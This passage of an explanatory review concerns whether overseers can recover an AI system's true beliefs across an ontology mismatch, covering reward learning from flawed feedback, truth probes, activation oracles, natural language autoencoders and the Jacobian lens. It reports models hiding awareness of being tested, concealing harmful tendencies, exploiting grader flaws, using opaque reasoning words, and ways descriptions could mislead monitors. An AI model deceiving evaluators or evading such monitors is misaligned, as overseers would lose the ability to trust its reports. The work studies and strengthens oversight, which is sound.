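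Assuming symmetry removes this ambiguity. If it makes no difference where in the grid the hand presses the button, all four pressing arrangements must have the same weight, p, and all the others must share a weight, q. The views in which the columns differ show that q = 0. The views in which they match show that (p + q)/2 = 0.5, so p = 1. Developers can then score an arrangement that the evaluator cannot see properly. For example, a hand directly above the button gets 0, although the evaluator would have given it 0.5.

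The developers need the symmetry assumption to settle what the feedback leaves open, but the feedback can't confirm that assumption. If the evaluator cared only about the top row, the developers would still conclude that pressing is worth 1 point everywhere. That conclusion would fit all the feedback and be wrong about both rows. Symmetry assumptions are reasonable for buttons, but it is less clear which symmetries a concept like "in control" has, or who could determine them.

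### Taking the features from a large model

Nobody could write out a covering set of features for the real world by hand, so Lang and Forré make a preliminary proposal to take the features from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. The network's representation of everything that happened would serve as f̂(τ). A version of the network adapted to mimic the evaluator would receive only the evaluator's observations, and its representation would serve as b̂(o). Developers would fit weights to the feedback using b̂(o), then apply those weights to f̂(τ).

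The proposal deliberately uses something close to the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues feared. A separate component imitates the evaluator and is meant to reproduce the evaluator's errors, so that they don't distort the weights.

The proposal requires the network to represent everything the evaluator cares about in a form that a linear map can extract. Work with sparse autoencoders gives some support for this, though networks store some concepts in non-linear form. Each feature must also mean the same thing in the mimic as in the original network. If adapting the mimic changed what a feature tracked, the weights fitted to that feature would reward something else when developers applied them to real events.

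The proposal also doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the ball example. If the mimic's features for "gripping" and "looks like gripping" always increase and decrease together, developers can't determine from the feedback which one to reward. They would have to find observations that separate the two features in the evaluator's mind.

Lang and Forré did not test any of this. Lang's doctoral thesis, *Mathematical developments in abstract information theory and safe reward learning*, likewise gives theoretical conditions and only outlines a practical method. Another chapter proves that a learned reward function can have a low error on its training data and still produce a policy that does much worse than the best one, because optimising for it changes which situations occur. A translation that was slightly wrong on ordinary videos could therefore be badly wrong on the ones an agent learned to produce.

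### Doubts about the assumptions

A linear function can represent values that depend on combinations of properties, because a combination can itself be a feature. For example, an evaluator who values a grip only if the ball stays intact can have a single feature for "gripped and intact". But 20 yes-or-no properties have over a million combinations, and the feedback has to determine a weight for each extra feature.

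It is less safe to assume that a linear translation exists for advanced systems. *Some thoughts on human abstractions* predicts that the ontologies of more capable models, especially superhuman ones, will diverge further from those of humans, though it cites the possibility that certain abstractions are universal as a reason for some hope. If the paper is right, a foundation model would become harder to use in this way as evaluators came to need it more.

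In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that existing methods for modelling evaluators' beliefs require developers to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't work for open-ended tasks. Their criticism applies to the paper that Lang and Forré built on, among others. Taking the features from a foundation model is meant to avoid this problem, which is why this untested part of the theory matters most.

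The theory also assumes that the evaluator has fixed weights and differs from an ideal judge only in beliefs, which may not be true of real evaluators. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's stated preferences between unfamiliar texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Some of these people may have had no strong preference. But if people's values shift with how researchers ask about them, there is no single set of weights w to recover. Wu also found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal but hardly changed the standard accuracy measure, so developers might not notice the problem from their usual checks.

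*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* proposes that people's preferences depend on how capable they think the agent is, as well as on what they believe happened in a clip. Someone comparing two robots that both stop short of the ball may prefer the one that looks better placed to reach it, but only if they think it is capable of doing so. A belief model that covered only the events in the clip would misclassify the expectation that the robot will reach the ball as a value.

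*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* suggests adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for annotators' knowledge and judgement, which is simpler and would be easier to add to existing training methods. However, an adjustment that only gave less weight to unreliable choices would not recover the value of a faked grip if every annotator had confidently made the same mistake.

Friedl and colleagues prove a more general limit for systems trained to answer questions. No training strategy that depends only on feedback and the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. An agent that gives the answers the evaluation would mark as true can do just as well in training as an honest one, and the two may differ only after training. The theorem doesn't show that dishonest agents are likely. Lang and Forré's proposal uses a network's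 internal representations as well as feedback, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but the proposal needs covering and completeness to supply what feedback lacks.

### An experiment with two cameras

Researchers could test the proposal on tasks where they know the truth and the evaluators don't. Evaluators would watch a robot through one camera, while a second camera recorded what really happened. The researchers would train one reward function in the ordinary way and another with a belief model, using the same feedback for both. They would then compare how the two functions scored faked grips that the evaluators had accepted as real.

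The researchers would need to ask some evaluators what they thought had happened. Without that, a failure could mean that the mimic had the wrong beliefs, that the network lacked a needed feature, or that the feedback left the values ambiguous. To see whether the method would help with a real ontology mismatch, they would have to repeat the test with a foundation model trained on data far from human language and labels, and let an agent optimise against the learned reward function. If the function still gave low scores to new tricks the agent discovered, evaluators could learn something about their own values from feedback they had given in error.

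## Whether a model's reported beliefs can be checked across a mismatch

Suppose developers build a tool to detect, from the internal activity of an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault, whether each plan leaves the diamond safe. The system sorts plans by whether the diamond will look safe on camera, while the evaluator cares whether it will really be there. Suppose also that the two categories coincide on 98% of the cases people can check and 80% of those they can't. A tool that reads the system's category perfectly would score 98% against correct labels. A tool that reads the evaluator's category but makes random mistakes 2% of the time would get the same score. On the cases nobody can check, the first tool would be right 80% of the time and the second 98%, but the developers couldn't tell from the test score which one they had.

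Checking more cases of the same kind doesn't help, because both tools would still score 98% on a million of them. The share of plans wrongly called safe can also be higher than the 80% suggests. If the diamond is safe in 500 of 1,000 unchecked plans, and every disagreement is a plan that only looks safe, the tool calls 700 plans safe and is wrong about 200 of them, or 29%.

Each tool makes about ten mistakes in 500 checked cases, so the kinds of mistakes are more informative than the score. The mistakes of the tool that reads appearance would all involve replicas, screens or hacked cameras, while random mistakes would have nothing in common. Cases that belong to one category but not the other are even more informative. Given 20 convincing fakes, the tool that reads appearance would get all 20 wrong, and the other would probably get at most one or two wrong. But evaluators can choose such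 cases only if they have thought of the rival category, and they have to know the truth about each case.

A wrong answer can also come from an ordinary error or from dishonesty, and the three causes tend to leave different signs.

| Sign | Error | Dishonesty | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state and answer | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Giving the system better evidence | Usually corrects the answer | May change only the internal state | Leaves the answer wrong |
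| Removing a reward for a false answer | No effect | May correct the answer | No effect |
| Where wrong answers occur | Where the evidence is poor | Where a false answer pays | Where the two categories come apart |

These signs are hard to use in practice. To compare a system's answer with its internal state, developers need a tool that reads the state in the evaluator's categories, and it is unclear whether they have one. A persistent error can also look like a mismatch, as Davidson's argument about belief and meaning suggests.

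### Four conditions for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for treating an internal state of a language model as a belief. *Accuracy* requires the state to be mostly right on questions whose answers we would expect the model to have learned. *Coherence* requires the state's values to be consistent, so that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to one. *Uniformity* requires the model to represent truth in the same way across different subjects. *Use* requires the state to help determine the model's output.

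Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither accuracy nor coherence alone is enough to identify a model's beliefs, because many internal structures could satisfy either. Uniformity, which means representing truth in the same way across domains, matters most for cases nobody has checked. If a model is uniform, a tool fitted to geography questions can also read its beliefs about chemistry. But uniformity comes in degrees, and they expect real models to be partly uniform.

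The vault system's category "looks safe on camera" could satisfy all four conditions. It is accurate on 98% of the checked cases. The probabilities that the diamond will and won't look safe add up to one. The system could represent appearance the same way for every kind of object, and it uses appearance to forecast video. The system would then have a real belief, but about the video rather than the diamond. The conditions help distinguish beliefs from accidental patterns, but they don't determine what a belief is about, which is the harder part of the task Chalmers set.

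### Truth probes

Early work on truth probes relied on coherence. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a probe that needs no labels. They turned each question into a statement and its negation, and trained the probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises a probe for answering 0.5 to everything. Across six models and ten datasets, the probes were about four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. They remained accurate when the prompt encouraged a model to answer wrongly. Since the method used no labels, it seemed that it might find what a model believed even where people were mistaken.

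Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* why the method can find something other than the model's knowledge. For any property that divides questions into two groups, a probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for one group and the reverse for the other has zero loss. When they added irrelevant words to the texts, the probes often detected those words. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes often predicted her opinion.

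The same reasoning applies to a human simulator. If people would accept "The diamond is safe", they would reject "The diamond is not safe", so a probe that reads what people would say has a loss close to zero. A coherence test therefore can't distinguish the truth from the opinion of any consistent person, even one who is consistently deceived.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes could recover an answer that a model doesn't give. They trained models to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". They then fitted probes to the Alice prompts and applied them to the Bob prompts. The best method closed 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used for fitting.

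This is encouraging evidence about dishonesty, because the models still represented the correct answer while giving a wrong one. It is weaker evidence about mismatch, because the questions had known answers in human categories and training had taught the models to tell right answers from wrong ones in those categories. An AI that had never needed the evaluator's category would not represent such an answer, so the probe could not find one.

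A probe that works on short questions may also fail later in a conversation. *Linear Representations in Language Models Can Change Dramatically over a Conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can represent something as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. Replaying a script that another model had written could produce similar changes. One explanation is that the probe's direction tracks what counts as true within the conversation, which in a short conversation is usually the same as what is actually true. If so, this is a small case of the 98% problem.

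The wording of a question can affect a model's answer as much as the topic does. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, taught models made-up biographies. The models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance when the researchers rephrased the questions to require a yes or no. Such a model may have no single internal state that counts as its belief about, for example, what one of these people likes to eat.

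### Questioning a model's internal activity

A probe scores one property chosen by a researcher, whereas an activation oracle can take any question in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues made an oracle by training a second copy of a model on about a million examples with known answers. Some examples asked about hidden instructions, some asked for a yes-or-no classification of a text, and the rest asked for the words before or after the recorded activity. To question the oracle, they recorded the original model's internal activity and inserted it into the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?"

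The fidelity tests used models with planted secrets. In one test, other researchers had trained the models to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looked inside the model. On hidden instructions written in code, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. These tests are better than testing the oracle on a summary because they require it to report something that is absent from the text.

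*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem with many other tests. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activity and then answer as any reader of that text would. For an evaluator, such an oracle has the same problem as the human simulator. If it rebuilt the vault's video and judged only by what the video showed, it would report a faked diamond as safe, even if the activity also contained evidence of the theft.

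The biographies partly tested whether oracles can read information that isn't in the text, because the prompt gave only a person's name. After full training, oracles for three open models identified facts such as a favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Oracles can therefore do this, but unreliably. They also guess when unsure, because their training doesn't teach them to express doubt.

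An oracle's training answers are all in human terms, and people could determine every one of them. The oracle therefore learns to connect the model's activity with human categories only on cases people have checked. If the model's own category differs slightly from the human one, the oracle can pass all its tests and then give a fluent but wrong answer about an unchecked case.

### Descriptions that can rebuild the activity

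Natural language autoencoders avoid the need for known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The verbaliser receives the internal activity at one word, h, and writes a short description of it in English. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an estimate of the activity, ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. The measure of fidelity is the fraction of variance explained,

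1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activity. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average scores 0. The researchers began by training both copies on summaries that Claude had written of the text so far, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. They mentioned Russian speakers long before the model answered in Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. The researchers could also edit a description and use the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activity. When they edited a description to replace a planned rhyme about a rabbit with one about a mouse,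 Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and often ended it with "mouse" or "house".

But the reconstruction score doesn't show that the words carry their ordinary meanings. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a short proof. Let V be the verbaliser, R the reconstructor and σ any rule that exchanges texts one for one, such as swapping every description of a safe diamond with the matching description of a stolen one. Apply σ to everything the verbaliser writes, and have the reconstructor undo it before reading. Then

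(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V,

so the reconstructed activity, and every score based on it, stays the same. A person who reads the new descriptions in plain English would believe the opposite of what the old ones conveyed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the information can't depend much on exact wording. These tests would not detect a consistent swap of meanings, because "the diamond is secure" and "le diamant est en sécurité" would be swapped along with "the diamond is safe". Starting from ordinary English summaries makes a complete swap unlikely, but it gives less protection against a small shift, such as a verbaliser that writes "the diamond is safe" whenever the activity represents a diamond that looks safe.

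Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, showed that the problem occurs in practice. They trained one autoencoder for a small Qwen model in the usual way, and another from summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. The usual one reached a reconstruction score of 0.70 and the other 0.68. Claude later judged that 7.6% of the claims in the usual autoencoder's descriptions fitted the text, compared with 0.7% for the other. Training for reconstruction had lowered the usual autoencoder's figure from 21%.

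These percentages come from a small model and a small dataset, and the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did much better. About 64% of its claims about themes and about a quarter of its claims about details were right. But its reconstruction score, 0.61, was lower than either Qwen autoencoder's. Zhang and Turner suggest that the last part of each description, which usually quotes the latest word correctly, may be enough for most of the reconstruction.

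Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain this by distinguishing identifying a state from describing what it does. Suppose a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough to reconstruct the state. The claim about a decision could then be false without lowering the score, as long as its wording doesn't move the reconstruction far from the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the trend was noisy and the claims were all about the text, not the model's reasoning.

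*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) identifies another weakness, which is that rewarding a single best guess at the activity can't distinguish some descriptions that differ. Suppose one description fits activity that is always either −1 or 1, and another fits activity spread in a bell curve with the same average and variance. The best single guess is 0 for both, with the same average error. The paper's method instead models the whole range of activity that a description fits, and it slowed the growth of false claims during training. It makes the descriptions more exact but doesn't tie their words to the evaluator's categories.

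### What readers learn from the descriptions

The most direct test of a description is whether someone who reads it can tell a true account from a false one. Denamganaï gave automated readers a true statement about a conversation to rank against close variants in which one or two claims were false. The score is the improvement in ranking when readers get the real evidence instead of shuffled evidence, divided by the largest improvement possible. For example, if a reader ranks the true statement above a false one 60% of the time with shuffled evidence, a score of 25% means it does so 70% of the time with the real evidence.

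A language model that read the descriptions gained 12% for a Qwen model and about 25% for a Gemma model, compared with 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. But readers could often tell which conversation a description came from, with gains of 58–74% for Qwen. The descriptions conveyed the topic well and the details badly, which fits the advice of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to read them for themes.

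A model's reported beliefs are easier to check when a transcript can settle whether they are true. Denamganaï also tested a harder case, whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer, which researchers can establish by removing the hint and asking again. A simple linear probe could find this information in the model's activity, but translating the activity into English lost it, and the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

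Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a Qwen model to judge a blog writer's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read a verbaliser's descriptions of its own activity than when it read the text. So the activity may contain knowledge that the model can't report when asked. The verbaliser, itself a capable language model, may also have worked out some of the answers from weaker clues.

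Bazzani and Mossing also found that every score improved early in training, but some later fell while reconstruction continued to improve. The scores that fell included those for naming a book's period and for mentioning a plausible method of solving a mathematical problem. Similarly, *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that better reconstruction of activity does not necessarily lead to better reconstruction of behaviour. The autoencoder with the highest reconstruction score may therefore not be the best one for oversight.

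Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Would this change your answer?*, with labels that don't depend on anyone's opinion of an explanation. In one case, Gemma misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two of the variables were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts. They asked another model to predict the effects of many such edits, with and without access to activation oracles, language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

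This result limits what an evaluator can expect from the tools on ordinary behaviour, but they have helped find hidden aims in other experiments. In one, auditors with a language autoencoder discovered, even without access to a model's training data, that the model was exploiting known flaws in the system that graded it. But the researchers had planted that aim through documents written in English, so a human description of it already existed.

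### A belief about being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to look for cases in which Claude suspected a test without saying so. They sampled 50 words from each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude had never voiced any suspicion. They flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

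The researchers acknowledge that nobody can observe Claude's true belief, so they checked whether the measure moved as expected. It tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic. It rose when they pushed Claude's activity towards a pattern associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed it away from that pattern. These checks are good evidence that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and ordinary use.

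Šekrst and Geld object that the state might represent artificial wording or the format of a benchmark instead of a belief about being tested. All three would probably change together when researchers make a test more realistic. To separate them, researchers would need artificial-looking messages from real users, and natural-looking tests that Claude has good reason to recognise. The ordinary coding sessions help somewhat, but most of them presumably didn't look like tests.

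### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read words from a model's activity without training a second model to write. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activity at one layer would affect the activity at the final layer, at that word and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts to get a table of numbers J for each layer. For activity h, the lens gives

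scores = softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where W is the table the model uses to turn its final activity into words, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. As Anthropic explains it, each word Claude knows has its own pattern of activity, and the presence of that pattern raises the chance that Claude will use the word sooner or later.

The words the lens shows can reveal thoughts that don't appear in the output. In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed the activity behind those words, Claude sometimes showed harmful tendencies it had concealed. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". When the researchers suppressed all the activity the lens reads, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. These interventions test how the activity affects the model's behavior,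 which a reconstruction score doesn't measure.

They show less about what the words mean. "Fake" on the lens means that the activity tends to make Claude say "fake". The lens doesn't show whether Claude applies "fake" to the same situations as an evaluator does, which depends on how Claude learned the word. If a vault system had learned to say "safe" of anything that looked safe, the lens would show "safe" for a stolen diamond that still looked safe, and suppressing that activity would change the system's plans as one would expect.

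The lens also captures only part of the model's activity, and most of the model's features lie outside that part. Its output is hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic version covers only concepts that a single unit of the model's vocabulary can express. A category that has no human word is therefore unlikely to appear in the output, except as a mixture of familiar ones. Language autoencoders may also miss such categories. At a score of 0.7, the reconstruction is missing 30% of the variance, which could well include categories that are hard to put into English. Pierucci and colleagues accordingly treat what the lens captures as one region of a larger system of representations, much of which the model may be unable to put directly into words.

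### When written reasoning uses words differently

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators often read it as a report of what the model thinks. Earlier studies that Šekrst and Geld review give reasons for caution, because models often kept the same answer when researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and sometimes followed a hint without mentioning it. These findings concern whether the reasoning causes the answer. A different problem arises if the reasoning does cause the answer but its words have changed meaning.

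*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "watchers", "disclaim" and "overshadow" in its reasoning in unusual ways that were sometimes hard to interpret. If "watchers" simply meant overseers, a dictionary entry would be enough to interpret it. If it meant overseers in some contexts and something else in others, a monitor that searched for the word would make mistakes that are hard to predict. A familiar word such as "safe" could change its meaning without anyone noticing, because it would not attract attention the way an unusual word does.

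Language autoencoders show how training could cause such drift. Their training rewards text that another network can use, whether or not people can read it. In some early experiments that skipped the English summaries, the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction improved. Denamganaï tested for private conventions by giving one autoencoder's descriptions to another's reconstructor. On Qwen's descriptions, the outside reconstructor did no worse than the one trained with them. On Gemma's, the outside reconstructor did worse than Gemma's own in some tests, which suggests that Gemma's two networks had developed conventions that the outside reconstructor didn't share.

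Reasoning that a model writes for itself is under similar pressure if training rewards only the final answer. Asking the model to define its words may not help much, since models have given poor definitions of trained words that they could use correctly. A better check would be to replace a suspicious word with its ordinary synonym and let the model continue. If replacing "watchers" with "overseers" leads to the same decisions in many contexts, the two words probably mean much the same to the model.

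### Keeping the video the same and changing the truth

The tools above don't show whether a reporter translates the system's belief about the diamond or its belief about appearance, or instead predicts what a person would say. Researchers could tell these possibilities apart in a simulated vault, where they know what happens to the diamond. They would train the reporter only on ordinary cases, then test it on pairs of cases that differ in one respect.

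| Change between the two cases | Belief about the diamond | Belief about appearance | Predicted human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the diamond, but the video is the same | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| The diamond is safe in both, but in one it seems to vanish from the video | Stays the same | Changes | Changes |
| The evaluator learns how to spot the fake | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes |

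For the last comparison, the reporter would need to know what the evaluator knows. If its answer changes, it is probably predicting the evaluator's judgement. If its answer doesn't change, it may still be imitating an average person, so this comparison can't rule out a human simulator.

The theft comparison is the most important. The researchers should reserve whole kinds of trick for testing, because a reporter trained on screens might learn to detect screens without learning anything about diamonds. They should also check that the predictor uses what the reporter reads. For example, they could copy the part of the activity that differs between matched cases from one case to the other, and see whether this changes both the reporter's answer and the predictor's forecast of the weight on the pedestal. If only the reporter's answer changed, the reporter might be working out the answer itself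 from traces that the predictor doesn't use.

Researchers would then have to repeat the experiment with predictors trained on data far from human language, since a predictor trained on captions may have learned the concept "diamond" from people. The experiment would be harder to run for "in control", because the matched cases require agreement about when people are in control and when they only seem to be. Researchers could start with narrower facts that people can check later, such as whether operators can still shut down a simulated power grid after the control panel starts showing false readings.
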